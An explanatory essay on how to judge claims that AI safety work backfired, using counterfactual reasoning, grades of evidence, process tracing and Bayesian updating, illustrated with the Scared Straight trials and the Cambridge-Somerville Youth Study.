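# Evidence standards for claims that an AI safety intervention backfired

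## What a backfire claim asserts

AI safety is research and policy that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It includes technical work on controlling AI systems, proposals for regulation, and public warnings that advanced AI could escape human control and wipe out humanity. Critics of the field, and some people in it, argue that these efforts have made AI more dangerous. Researchers in medicine, education and crime prevention have faced similar complaints for much longer and have developed ways to test them.

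The philosopher Émile Torres made one of the bluntest backfire claims in the Salon article *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024). Torres argued that the people who warn most loudly about AI, whom Torres calls "doomers", have also done the most to speed it up. According to the article, they founded AI companies, funded others, and spread the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Torres wrote that without them "there probably wouldn't be an AGI race right now at all".

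If warning about AI really did help to create the race, and so backfired, four things must be true:

- The intervention occurred: people gave the warnings, and gave them early enough to matter.
- The outcome is worse than in the counterfactual, which is what would have happened had the intervention not taken place.
- The warnings caused the difference, rather than something else that happened in the same years.
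- The harm exceeded whatever good the warnings did.

Nobody doubts that people gave warnings, but the timing needs checking because some critics complain instead that AI companies talk up the danger to promote themselves. Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 62-page discussion from October 2013 in which Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, debated the risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best known of the people who gave early warnings. The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI did not exist yet, so the order of events is at least compatible with Torres's claim.

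The intervention is harder to identify. Much of the evidence in Salon concerns money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who regards AI as the biggest risk of the century, invested early in the AI company DeepMind and later led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. An investment can speed up a company even if no warning had any effect. Torres connects the investments to the warnings by adding that Yudkowsky's blog posts had persuaded Tallinn of the danger. That may well be right, but the claim then has more causal steps to test.

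The article also changes its counterfactual. It claims in one place that there would be no race, and in another that DeepMind might not have got started without a conference that Yudkowsky co-founded, "or at least not when it did". That qualification allows that the race would still have happened, but later by some unstated amount of time. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the same shift within two sentences in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, writing that without the doomers' exaggerations about AI the present situation might never have arisen, or people might at least have had longer to get ready for it. Evidence that safety advocates sped up the race can fall far short of showing that it would not have happened without them.

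In principle, a correct counterfactual settles the question of cause, because it differs from the real world only by the intervention and its effects, but nobody can observe one. Researchers instead use a stand-in, such as a similar town or the trend of earlier years, which may differ for reasons unrelated to the intervention. Computer chips improved and machine learning produced striking results during the same years as the warnings, and either might have drawn companies in. Some testimony, however, supports the warnings as a cause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision to start OpenAI", as DT Next reported. Torres does not try to estimate the good that the warnings may have done.

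### Backfire, failure, cost and partial harm

An intervention backfires when the outcome its backers wanted to improve ends up worse than it would have been without the intervention. Many writers use the word more loosely. *The dark side of streaking*, a study of people who try to run every day, uses it for any unintended negative consequence. Nearly every intervention backfires in that sense, so we can't tell from the word whether an intervention was a mistake.

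Suppose a town installs a new kind of road crossing that prevents 30 accidents in its first year and causes 12, perhaps because drivers brake without warning. The 12 accidents are a partial harm, which is a harmful effect of an intervention, whatever its total effect. Net harm occurs only when the harmful effects outweigh the benefits on the outcome in question. The crossing does no net harm here, because the town has 18 fewer accidents than it would have had without it. If the crossing had prevented 12 accidents and caused 30, it would have done net harm, and it would also have backfired, because accidents are what the town set out to reduce. Net harm on some other outcome, such as noise, would count against the crossing but would not be a backfire.

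None of this can be read off the accident count alone. Here are four towns, each of which had 100 accidents in the year before it installed the crossing:

| Accidents with the crossing | Accidents there would have been without it | Effect of the crossing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 150 | 30 fewer | Benefit |
| 120 | 120 | None | Failure |
| 120 | 105 | 15 more | Backfire |
| 90 | 80 | 10 more | Backfire |

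In the top row, accidents rose from 100 to 120, but the crossing was still a success because they would have reached 150 without it. The crossing in the bottom row did harm even though accidents fell, since they would have fallen further without it. A critic who points to the rise, or a mayor who points to the fall, is comparing accidents now with accidents in the past. The comparison that matters is with the number of accidents there would have been without the crossing, which is the missing column.

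A failed intervention leaves the outcome where it would have been anyway. A cost is what the intervention uses up, such as money, staff or the extra minute drivers spend waiting. Neither is a backfire. A single programme can produce several of these results at once. *Development of a framework of potential adverse effects of interventions*, a study from health education, describes a British trial of a school improvement scheme, Achievement for All, which had no effect on attendance and set back pupils' progress in reading. The scheme therefore failed on attendance and backfired on reading. The study calls the second result a "paradoxical" effect and distinguishes it from side effects, which accompany an intended effect and so correspond to partial harm.

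*Behavioral interventions for waste reduction*, a review of 99 experimental studies, describes a parking policy that did partial harm. The policy cut traffic from non-residents but led residents to own more cars. Whether the town benefited overall depends on how much residents drove the additional cars and on whether the aim was quieter streets or fewer cars.

### How the choice of yardstick can reverse the verdict

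In disputes about AI, too, the choice of outcome often determines whether an intervention counts as having backfired. "AI arrived sooner" and "AI became more dangerous" are different outcomes, but people regularly offer evidence for one as proof of the other. Richard Ngo, who once worked at OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that researchers in alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) played a major part in advancing what AI can do. He is confident of this, but says he is not confident that the acceleration was bad for the world, because judging that requires reasoning about consequences on a scale that he cannot do reliably.

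Concluding that an intervention increased danger because it brought AI sooner requires a further premise, usually that people needed the lost time. The researcher Wei Dai supplies one in an argument reproduced in *Quotes*, a compilation of recent writing on backfire risks. Dai argues that company leaders can easily understand some safety problems and are unlikely to release a system while those problems remain open. Solving them therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time for the obscure problems that leaders would overlook. Someone who thinks the extra time would have been wasted can agree that the release comes sooner without agreeing that this makes it more dangerous.

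An intervention can also make AI more dangerous without changing when it arrives. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an early critique of the company, argues that DeepMind once had a large enough lead to stop and check its work, and that it lost this margin when a close rival appeared.

Other critics apply yet another standard. In Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), the journalist Matthew Petti objects that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent, harder to control and more concentrated in a few hands. Some safety advocates would count the concentration as a gain. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher quoted in *Quotes*, explains that two leading companies can coordinate more easily than ten and are easier for governments to regulate, though she also warns that very powerful small groups have historically been bad for everyone else. Her interviewer,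 Rob Wiblin, observes that well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI anywhere from one in a thousand to one in two. Concentrating the technology may seem justified if the chance is one in two, but if it is one in a thousand, the same policy creates more risk than it removes, and so backfires if the outcome being judged is catastrophe of any kind. People with different estimates could therefore agree on every observable effect of the policy and still disagree about whether it backfired.

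The time horizon matters as much. If the crossing prevents 18 accidents on balance in its first year, and careless habits then add 10 in each of the next three, the town is 12 accidents worse off after four years. Anyone who evaluated the crossing after only twelve months would have judged it a success. *What just happened?* quotes a long-term defence of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. In it, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that avoiding RLHF would slow progress now but make it faster and more abrupt later, once people realised what the systems could do. Ngo replies that work done early usually lets people do more work later, so a push forward tends to compound. He also complains that defenders of such arguments "can always construct counterfactuals which are worse than our current situation".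 The complaint is fair, but it applies equally to critics, since they can always construct counterfactuals in which things went better.

A backfire claim compares an intervention with its absence. If the town could have prevented 40 accidents by spending the same money on speed cameras, the crossing, which prevented 18, was the poorer choice, but it did not backfire. Critics of AI safety sometimes make only the weaker claim that the money or attention should have gone elsewhere, which deserves a separate answer.

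### Five grades of evidence

Claims about backfire rest on anything from a paragraph of speculation to a set of randomised trials. Five grades, from weakest to strongest, keep them apart:

1. Argued mechanism: someone gives a reasoned account of how the intervention could do harm. This can establish that backfire is possible, and it tells researchers where to look. A formal model belongs here too, however careful its mathematics, until somebody tests it against events.
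2. Observed association: the intervention and the worse outcome appear together, or one after the other. This can establish that there is something to explain.
3. Traced single case: researchers follow one case from intervention to outcome and look for the traces that each rival explanation should have left, a method called process tracing. This can establish that the intervention contributed in that case. It seldom shows by how much, or whether the same would happen elsewhere.
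4. Controlled comparison: researchers compare people or places that had the intervention with similar ones that did not. This can establish that the intervention made things worse there, and roughly by how much.
5. Replicated controlled comparison: independent comparisons find the same harm. This can establish that the first result was no fluke and that the harm is likely to recur in similar conditions.

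In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues for a mechanism in which extinction warnings double as a sales pitch. This is plausible, since a machine able to end the world sounds capable enough for ordinary business tasks, but it doesn't show that any investor or customer has reasoned this way. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes an association between AI companies' years of warnings that their technology could become extremely dangerous and the enormous growth of their business over the same period. The warnings may have fed the growth, but it is just as possible that better systems produced both by alarming researchers and attracting customers.

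*Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, an essay by the blogger henryaj, gives part of a traced case, drawing on the journalist Karen Hao's account of OpenAI. Amodei, then at the company and already worried about AI, pressed it to use all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer on one language model, while many colleagues doubted that the idea would work. Their doubts are evidence against the explanation that OpenAI would have done the same without him. They don't show what other companies would have done, however, and the essay concedes that "the counterfactual is unknown".

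Controlled comparisons are stronger, but they need careful reading because one study can contain claims of quite different grades. *London Education and Inclusion Project (LEIP)* reports on a trial that randomly assigned whole schools to a programme meant to reduce exclusions. Overall the programme failed. Within particular groups of pupils, the researchers found mostly no effect, though some young people did worse than those in the comparison schools. The researchers suggest that design and delivery problems were to blame, perhaps together with pupils picking up bad behaviour from one another. The poor results come from a controlled comparison, but this explanation for them is closer to an argued mechanism.

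Replication matters because some results look harmful by chance. Of the 99 studies in *Behavioral interventions for waste reduction*, four reported statistically significant negative outcomes. If researchers tested 99 measures that had no effect, each on one outcome at the conventional 5% threshold, two or three would appear significantly harmful by chance. The four results may still be true, but it would be wise to replicate any one of them before basing a policy on it.

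A grade measures how well the evidence supports a claim, not how much the claim matters. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggests in an interview excerpted in *Quotes* that alignment research might give people a false sense of security and lead them to move on too early. This is only an argued mechanism, but if it were true, the consequences could be far worse than those of the best-documented parking policy. A low grade is a reason to look for evidence, and doesn't justify treating the harm as established or forgetting about it.

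Missing evidence of harm also doesn't show that an intervention is safe, let alone that it helps, because often nobody has looked. Stratil, Biallas and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipating & assessing adverse consequences of public health interventions*, call the topic largely overlooked. *Communities in charge of alcohol (CICA)*, the plan for a trial of local alcohol advisers, notes that few public health evaluations explicitly search for unintended harm. The trial's planners drew up a "dark logic model", a chart made in advance of the ways their programme might hurt people, so that they would know what to measure. *Young People's Attitude Toward Positive Psychology Interventions* found little research on whether exercises such as writing letters of gratitude can leave people feeling worse. It gives two possible reasons for the gap, one of which is that such exercises may rarely go wrong.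 A study that looks for harm and finds none is evidence against harm if it was large enough to detect it, but the intervention may still have had no effect at all.

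## How to work out what would have happened otherwise

A randomised trial gives the best estimate of what would have happened without the intervention. Suppose 40 towns want the new crossing and researchers draw lots to choose the 20 that get it. Traffic, weather and local driving habits also affect accidents, but they don't influence the draw, so they should differ between the two groups only by chance, as *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (Fearon, 1991) explains. If the towns with crossings then have more accidents than the others, and the difference is too large to be explained by chance, the crossing backfired on average, though it may have helped in a few towns.

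Researchers who can't assign an intervention at random must rely on an assumption. If they compare towns that chose to build crossings with towns that did not, they assume that both groups would have had similar accident records without the crossings. This assumption is wrong if towns tend to build crossings where the roads are already getting more dangerous.

A natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than researchers expose some groups to a change more than others, can make the assumption easier to believe. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, describes Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken's study of attempts to assassinate political leaders. Such attempts may be more common in countries that are already unstable, so comparing these countries with calm ones would be misleading. Jones and Olken instead compared successful attempts with failed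 ones, treating whether an attempt succeeded as a matter of luck. The successful attempts affected the likelihood of war and of institutional change, which is strong evidence that individual leaders matter.

Researchers cannot test the claim that warnings about AI created the race to build AGI by comparing races with and without warnings, because there has been only one race. They also cannot rerun the past twenty years without the warnings.

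### Events that happened only once

According to Fearon, researchers studying an event of this sort can either look for similar real cases or imagine the same case without the supposed cause and argue about what would have followed. Sometimes the argument is trivial. For example, nobody needs a statistical study to show that a gunshot through the heart caused a death. Usually the argument depends on general principles about how people behave and detailed knowledge of the period.

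In 1996 the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging counterfactual arguments, all of which Virmajoki (2020) discusses in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*. A sound counterfactual states clearly what is different, changes as little of history as possible, and rests on assumptions that are consistent with each other. It also agrees with established theory and statistics, and has testable implications.

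Torres's claim that there would probably be no AGI race without the "doomers" is unclear even on the first of these. It might mean that Yudkowsky never started a blog, that one conference never took place, or that nobody anywhere worried about AI. Virmajoki shows why this matters with a breakfast example. With no oatmeal in the kitchen, Virmajoki would have eaten bread if the children had finished the oatmeal, but probably not if nobody had been to the shop, because then there would have been no bread either.

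The smaller the imagined change, the easier it is to say what would have followed. The plot to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 could easily have failed, so historians can imagine that he survived without changing the rest of Europe. Levy contrasts this with the idea that a democratic Soviet Union would have avoided the Cold War. Whatever made the country democratic by 1945 would have changed so much else that nobody could isolate the effect of democracy. Similarly, it is easier to work out what would have happened if a conference had been cancelled than if nobody had feared AI, although critics are usually more interested in the second question. Virmajoki adds that imagining a far-fetched change can still identify a real cause, but we may have no similar cases to check it against.

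The imagined change must also be compatible with everything the argument keeps the same, a requirement philosophers call cotenability. Fearon's main example is the theory that one cause of the First World War was the "cult of the offensive", the belief that whoever attacked first would have a great advantage. Stephen Van Evera argued that if leaders had recognised the strength of defence, the crisis of July 1914 would probably have stayed local. Scott Sagan replied that states with purely defensive armies could not have made credible threats on behalf of their allies, which might have led to war in a different way.

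The AI claim has a similar weakness. The belief that machines could become extremely powerful gives some people a reason to be afraid and others a reason to build them. If we imagine a world without that belief, we lose many of the builders' motives along with the warnings, but if we keep it, somebody else would probably have given the warnings. A critic therefore has to say which beliefs remain in the imagined world. Defenders who answer that the warnings were bound to happen also need to show that removing them would have changed something else that affected the result. Fearon points out that being bound to happen has no direct bearing on whether the warnings were a cause.

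Finally, the principle that connects cause and result should have other consequences that we can check. If warnings attract founders by making a technology sound powerful, warnings about other frightening technologies should have attracted founders too, and investors should move money after prominent warnings, which event studies of share prices can test. The principle doesn't have to hold every time. Theda Skocpol linked foreign threats to social revolutions. Barbara Geddes assembled evidence against a fixed rule linking the two, but Sekhon argues that the same data support the claim that threats make revolutions more likely. Similarly, warnings about AI could have made people more likely to become founders even though most people who read them founded nothing.

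Levy also advises keeping the chain of events short. If an argument needs five steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a 33% chance. An argument that a blog post led to an investor, a company, a rival company, a race and then a catastrophe has at least five steps.

### Four tests for traces of a cause

An account of what would have happened otherwise is more convincing when process tracing finds evidence that the proposed cause was operating. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) sets out four tests, building on work by Van Evera and Andrew Bennett. He illustrates them with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze".

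- A straw in the wind makes an explanation slightly more or less plausible. Holmes learns that Straker was carrying a bill for an expensive dress that his wife knew nothing about. Straker may have had a mistress and money troubles, and so a motive for fixing the race, but the bill does not prove it.
- A hoop test can eliminate an explanation but not confirm it. Somebody hid opium in the stable boy's curry, and only a member of Straker's household could have arranged for curry that night. This rules out Simpson, a suspect from outside.
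- A smoking gun strongly supports an explanation if investigators find it, while its absence does only modest damage. Straker had an unusual surgical knife. If no innocent reason for it is believable, the knife confirms that he planned to injure the horse.
- A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates all the others. Single clues rarely do this, but several can do it together. Holmes rules out Simpson, and also suicide, since Straker could not have shattered his own skull. The remaining clues point to the horse, which kicked Straker when he tried to lame it.

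The same clue can serve as a different kind of test depending on what the investigator assumes. A detective who is convinced that a timid man could never commit a savage murder will treat Simpson's timidity as a failed hoop test, which rules him out. A more cautious detective will treat it as a straw in the wind, which makes his guilt less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Altman's remark that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI" raises the same difficulty. It is close to a smoking gun if company founders would be unlikely to say such a thing unless it were true, but a straw in the wind if they enjoy teasing their critics. The order of events is a hoop test, and the 2013 discussion between Amodei and Yudkowsky helps the claim pass it.

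### Putting numbers on the tests

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, replaces the four categories with a continuous scale. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, apply it in this form:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if a rival explanation is true)

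Suppose a critic claims that a published warning led an investor to put money into an AI company. Before looking at any records, we give this a 30% chance, and a 70% chance that the investor had other reasons. We then find a private note, written before the investment, in which the investor gives the warning as a reason. We estimate a 40% chance of finding such a note if the claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false.

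Out of 1,000 cases like this one, the claim would be true in 300 and false in 700. Of these, 120 of the true cases and 35 of the false ones would produce a note, so the claim would be true in 120 of the 155 cases with a note, or about 77%. The formula gives the same answer, because odds of 3 to 7 multiplied by 8 are 24 to 7.

Now suppose we found no note and looked instead for any sign that the investor had come across the warning before investing. We would expect to find one with probability 0.95 if the claim is true. Many investors read such warnings without acting on them, so we put the probability at 0.4 if the claim is false. We search thoroughly and find nothing. We would expect to find nothing in 15 of the 300 cases where the claim is true and 420 of the 700 where it is false. The claim's probability therefore falls from 30% to 15 in 435, or about 3%.

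Starting from 30% each time, these are the possible results:

| What investigators look for | If they find it | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A private note giving the warning as a reason (smoking gun) | 77% | 21% |
| A sign that the investor had seen the warning (hoop test) | 50% | 3% |

Finding the note helps the claim far more than failing to find it hurts. With the hoop test, missing evidence hurts the claim far more than finding it would help. In both cases, how much missing evidence counts depends on a proper search. If the investor threw away all old papers, the lack of a trace is very weak evidence against the claim.

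The probability of the evidence if a claim is false is often hard to judge, because the claim can be false in many ways. Fairfield and Charman therefore compare the claim with specific rival explanations. Suppose detectives find a suspect's glove at a murder scene. If the only other suspect is the owner's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it, the glove might well be there even if its owner is innocent. That is much less likely if the only other suspect is a stranger. The rival explanations should also exclude one another, but several motives may have operated together. Fairfield and Charman handle this by listing the mixtures separately: mainly the warning, mainly profit, or both about equally.

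Investigators must also avoid counting evidence twice. If a newspaper quotes the investor's note, the article adds almost no evidence beyond the note. Someone who treated them as two independent pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by 8 twice and become 96% confident.

A nearly certain result from process tracing would still leave much of a backfire claim unproven. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* (2017), a short guide for evaluators, explains that the method can show how and why a cause produced an effect, but cannot estimate an intervention's net effect. Even if the warning did persuade the investor, the company might still have found the money elsewhere.

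### When several causes were each enough

Lawyers often use the "but for" test, under which something caused a result if the result would not have happened without it. This works well except in cases of overdetermination, where several causes were each enough to produce the result. If two people independently start fires and either fire alone would have burned down the house, the house would still have burned down if only one of them had started a fire. The test therefore wrongly implies that neither fire caused the damage.

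Legal scholars have an alternative called NESS, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, something is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the result but would not have been enough without it. Each fire counts as a cause because it belongs to such a set that leaves out the other fire.

The test also works when no single cause is enough. Suppose an AI company needs $10 million to start and three investors give $5 million each. Removing any one investor would not stop the company from starting, because the other two still provide $10 million. But each investor is a necessary part of a sufficient pair, so all three contributed. A fourth person who only sent good wishes did not contribute, because any set that was sufficient with the good wishes would also be sufficient without them.

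NESS helps identify who contributed to an outcome, and perhaps who deserves blame, but it does not by itself establish that an intervention backfired. If the three investors acted because of three separate warnings, no single warning made a difference to whether the company started, but the three together did. A critic can therefore be right that a movement backfired even if no individual member's actions did, so the conclusion depends on whether the critic imagines history without the whole movement or without one member.

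The example also shows why shares of credit need not add up to 100%. If only two investors had given $5 million each, removing either would have stopped the company, so each could claim 100% of the credit and the total would be 200%. With three investors, removing any one makes no difference, so the total is zero. People can agree on a rule that makes the shares add up to 100%, but the resulting shares don't show what would have happened without a particular contributor. The same caution applies to estimates of how much of ChatGPT's success was due to human feedback.

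Comparing the importance of two causes requires more than one imagined world. To show that warnings mattered more than better computer chips, a critic using Fearon's method would have to describe at least two worlds, one with the warnings but without the better chips, and one with the chips but without the warnings. Describing only the second would not be enough to compare the two causes.

The "but for" test can also count too many things as causes. Pascal suggested that history would have been different if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, because Antony might not have fallen in love with her. Even if he was right, few people would call her nose a cause of the First World War. One answer Fearon considers is that a cause should make the particular result more likely, and her nose made that war no more likely than countless other possible histories. Likewise, a company might never have been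 founded without a chance meeting at a safety conference, but that wouldn't show that safety conferences tend to produce AI companies.

### How much sooner?

In 1965, an attack on an American base at Pleiku preceded a major escalation of the Vietnam War. Levy quotes McGeorge Bundy, a US national security adviser, as saying, "Pleikus are like streetcars; if you miss one, another will come along shortly." Bundy was describing replaceability, which is the extent to which something else would have done the same job, and how much later. Without that attack, another would probably have been the occasion for escalating.

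For a new technology or company, "How much sooner did it happen?" is often a better question than "Would it have happened anyway?" The answer to the second question depends on an unstated deadline, because something can be very unlikely within two years and almost certain within thirty. The first question allows for a partial effect, and it also suits claims such as Torres's remark that DeepMind might not have started "when it did".

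Suppose a safety advocate founds an AI company. Without them, there is a 50% chance that someone else would have founded a similar one a year later, a 30% chance that it would have taken three years, and a 20% chance that nobody would have done so within ten. If we count the last possibility as a ten-year delay, the founder brought the company forward by an average of 3.4 years. If we said only that the company was 80% likely to have existed anyway, the founder would appear to have made little difference. Two of the 3.4 years come from the 20% chance that nobody would have founded a similar company within ten years, so that possibility is the one most worth investigating.

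Evidence about replacements comes from the plans, beliefs and resources of the people who might have stepped in. Frank Harvey examined the beliefs of Al Gore and his likely advisers, the failures of American intelligence and the pressure of public opinion to judge whether Gore would have invaded Iraq as president. He concluded that Gore probably would have. For an AI company, the equivalent evidence would be its rivals' budgets, hiring and internal proposals at the time.

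A replacement may also behave differently, and a delay can change what people do in the meantime. Richard Ned Lebow has argued that if the archduke had survived in 1914, Russia's growing strength would have forced Germany to adopt a more defensive plan by 1917, making war less likely. Levy replies that German leaders would have seen this coming and had a strong reason to fight first. So someone who claims that AI would have arrived three years later has to consider what companies and governments would have done in that time, including whether they would have tried to shorten the delay.

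### The objection that analysts choose the answer

All these methods leave a good deal to the analyst's judgement. In the example of the investor's note, we assumed a rival explanation in which the investor simply wanted profit, so we gave the note a probability of only 0.05 if the claim was false. But an investor who wanted profit and also liked to appear principled might easily write the note. If we raise that probability to 0.2 to allow for this, the note raises the probability of the claim from 30% to 46%, not 77%. Keeping the 0.05 but starting from 10% gives a similar result, 47%.

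An analyst who already dislikes AI safety, or works in it, can choose a counterfactual that suits their view. Levy warns of "counterfactuals of convenience", invented to support a favourite interpretation. Even an impartial analyst can misjudge what would have happened, because people who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how likely the outcome was beforehand. *Updating Bayesian(s)* (Zaks, 2020) criticises Bayesian process tracing for its lack of clear guidelines and the neglect of its limitations.

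Fairfield and Charman concede that the numbers involve "a substantial dose of arbitrariness", but they do not think this makes the exercise useless. They suggest that analysts repeat the calculation with different starting probabilities, or publish only the strength of the evidence and let readers supply their own starting probabilities. If a new rival explanation turns up, analysts should add it and start again. *Understanding Bayesianism* (Bennett, Fairfield and Charman, 2021), a reply to Zaks, gives further guidance on keeping explanations mutually exclusive and comparing more than two.

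The most persuasive reply is that ordinary prose involves the same choices but leaves them unstated, as when a writer calls something "telling" or "hardly surprising". Two people who write their numbers down can see where they differ. If they disagree only about whether to give the note 0.05 or 0.2, their dispute is about how often investors write flattering notes about themselves, and they can check other investors' papers.

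People can apply Tetlock and Belkin's criteria and still accept different theories. Tetlock and Belkin were disturbed to find that each school of thought could produce its own favourite counterfactuals. Virmajoki is less troubled by this and proposes mapping the histories that each theory allows, so that readers can see which conclusions depend on the choice of theory.

The choice of starting probability also matters less when the evidence is strong. Someone who initially gave the critic's claim a 60% chance, twice our figure, would lower it to 11% after a thorough search found no sign that the investor had ever seen the warning.

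## Crime prevention programmes that increased offending

In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began giving talks to teenagers who were in trouble or seemed to be heading for it. To frighten the teenagers away from crime, the prisoners acted aggressively and told stories of rape and murder, some of them exaggerated. The programme became famous through *Scared Straight*, a 1978 documentary that was shown on television the following year. According to the film, 16 of 17 delinquents stayed out of trouble for three months after their visit. More than 30 other places in the United States copied the programme (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013, *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*). A version in Maryland cost less than a dollar per visitor.

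The film had no comparison group, so viewers could not tell how many of the 17 would have stayed out of trouble anyway. In 1982 the criminologist James Finckenauer published a trial with a comparison group. He randomly assigned about 80 young people in New Jersey either to attend the programme or to receive nothing, and checked court records for the next six months. Of those who attended, 41% committed new offences, compared with 11% of those who did not. So 89% of the comparison group stayed out of trouble for six months without the programme, twice as long as the film's follow-up. The teenagers in the film may have been more troubled, but their 94% success rate over three months is no evidence that the visits worked.

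### What the trials of prison visits found

Petrosino and colleagues found nine trials of such programmes, which researchers had published between 1967 and 1992. They covered 946 young people in eight states, almost all of them male. Seven trials gave the information needed to compare how many people in each group reoffended, and the review reports percentages for six of these:

| Trial | Reoffended after the programme | Reoffended without it |
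|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1967 | 43% | 17% |
| Illinois, 1979 | 17% | 12% |
| Virginia, 1981 | 41% | 39% |
| Texas, 1981 | 36% | 28% |
| New Jersey, 1982 | 41% | 11% |
| California, 1983 | 81% | 67% |

The seventh, a second Michigan trial, found almost no difference. Only the 1967 Michigan trial and the New Jersey trial had statistically significant results on their own, but all seven results were in the direction of harm. If the visits had no effect, each result would be about equally likely to be in either direction, and the chance of all seven being in the direction of harm would be about 1 in 128.

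Pooling the seven trials gives an odds ratio of 1.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.20 to 2.36. Suppose 30 out of 100 young people would reoffend without a visit, which is close to the average in the table. Multiplying their odds of reoffending, 30 to 70, by 1.68 gives about 50 to 70, or 42 in every 100. The visits would therefore add about 12 offenders per 100, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 20. The increase depends on how likely the group was to reoffend without a visit. At New Jersey's rate of 11 in 100, the same odds ratio would add about six offenders per 100, and at California's rate of 67 it would add about ten.

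Two of the trials had serious flaws. In New Jersey, some of the agencies that referred young people ignored the random assignment, and the programme group had more people who already had a record. Among the agencies that followed the rules, the gap shrank to 31% against 17%. The second Michigan trial dropped people who failed to turn up, and teenagers who skip a prison visit may well differ from those who go. When Petrosino and colleagues left out both trials, the odds ratio was still 1.68, with a wider interval of 1.10 to 2.58.

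Van der Put, Boekhout van Solinge and colleagues (2021) reached a less negative conclusion in *Effects of Awareness Programs on Juvenile Delinquency*. They analysed 13 studies with 1,536 participants and found no significant effect in either direction. Some of the studies lacked random assignment, and the average combined offending with other outcomes, such as attitudes to crime, which improved. Better attitudes don't always mean less offending. In the California trial, participants did better than the comparison group on all eight measures of attitude, but police arrested more of them.

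The newer analysis's result for delinquency alone, which was very close to zero, is harder to dismiss. Unlike the earlier review, the analysis included young people's own reports of their offending and results from later follow-ups, both of which were more favourable to the programmes. Police and court records miss many crimes, but teenagers may also hide crimes from researchers. Later follow-ups are weaker because participants drop out. The Virginia results turned in the programme's favour at nine and twelve months, by which time the researchers had lost 42% and then 55% of the participants. The evidence of harm is therefore much stronger for the first months after a visit than for later years. Neither analysis found that the visits reduce crime.

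Nobody knows why the visits did harm. Finckenauer suggested that teenagers might have come to admire the prisoners, or taken the intimidation as a dare to prove that they weren't scared. Petrosino and colleagues initially suspected that the harshest talks did the most damage. However, the 1967 Michigan programme, which had one of the worst results, apparently consisted only of tours of a reformatory. Van der Put and colleagues also found no sign that confrontational programmes did worse than gentle ones. Replicated controlled comparisons support the finding of harm, but the proposed mechanisms have only been argued for. Many claims that AI safety interventions backfired offer a detailed mechanism but no measured harm.

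Arnold Shapiro, who produced the film, objects that the trials are old and the programmes have since changed a great deal. Petrosino and colleagues reply that results did not improve from the earliest of the seven trials to the latest, and that anyone who runs a new version should test it. That is reasonable, but they admit that government agencies would struggle to justify paying for such a test, because so many researchers already think the programme is useless or harmful.

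### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

Richard Clarke Cabot, a Harvard physician, wanted to prevent delinquency by giving boys a dependable adult friend. His staff rated 650 boys from working-class areas of Cambridge and Somerville, Massachusetts, on 142 characteristics, including health, home life and aggressiveness, and used the ratings to match them in 325 pairs. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair would get a counsellor, with a few exceptions, such as brothers, whom the staff kept together. *Cohort Profile*, by Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022), reports that from 1939 to 1945 counsellors visited their assigned boys about twice a month, tutored them, took them on trips, encouraged them to go to summer camp and advised their families. The other boys got no special help. Wartime shortages forced the study to drop 72 pairs, leaving 506 boys.

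Two early follow-ups found no significant effect on crime, which suggested that the programme had failed but not that it had backfired. By 1948, 96 of the boys with counsellors had appeared in court, compared with 92 of the others (both figures include the dropped pairs). By 1956, 107 of the 253 remaining boys with counsellors had a conviction for a serious crime, compared with 95 of their partners, although the boys with counsellors had fewer convictions in total.

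In the late 1970s the criminologist Joan McCord traced almost all of the men, who were by then about 47 on average. Those who had been given counsellors were significantly more likely to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness, to have stress-related conditions such as high blood pressure, and to have died before 35. They also had less prestigious jobs and were less satisfied with their work. Among the men who had committed at least one crime, those from the programme were more likely to have committed another.

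This last comparison is weaker than it looks because it covers only the men who went on to offend, and the coin toss made only the two whole groups similar. McCord also measured many outcomes, which made it more likely that some would look harmful by chance, though chance alone would not usually produce so many pointing the same way.

A later team, Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), traced the men again 72 years after the programme ended. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality 72 Years* reports no significant difference in deaths between the two groups. In the 235 pairs that could be analysed, 220 of the men with counsellors had died, compared with 210 of the men they were paired with. Across the full groups, the median age at death was 69 for men who had been in the programme and 70 for those who had not.

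The harm cannot have worn off, because death is permanent. Either the early deaths were a real effect that became hard to see once nearly everyone had died, or the original difference was due to chance. The new analysis cannot show which. It found that men from the programme were 1.15 times as likely to die before 40, with an interval from 0.55 to 2.43, so the programme might have nearly halved the risk or more than doubled it.

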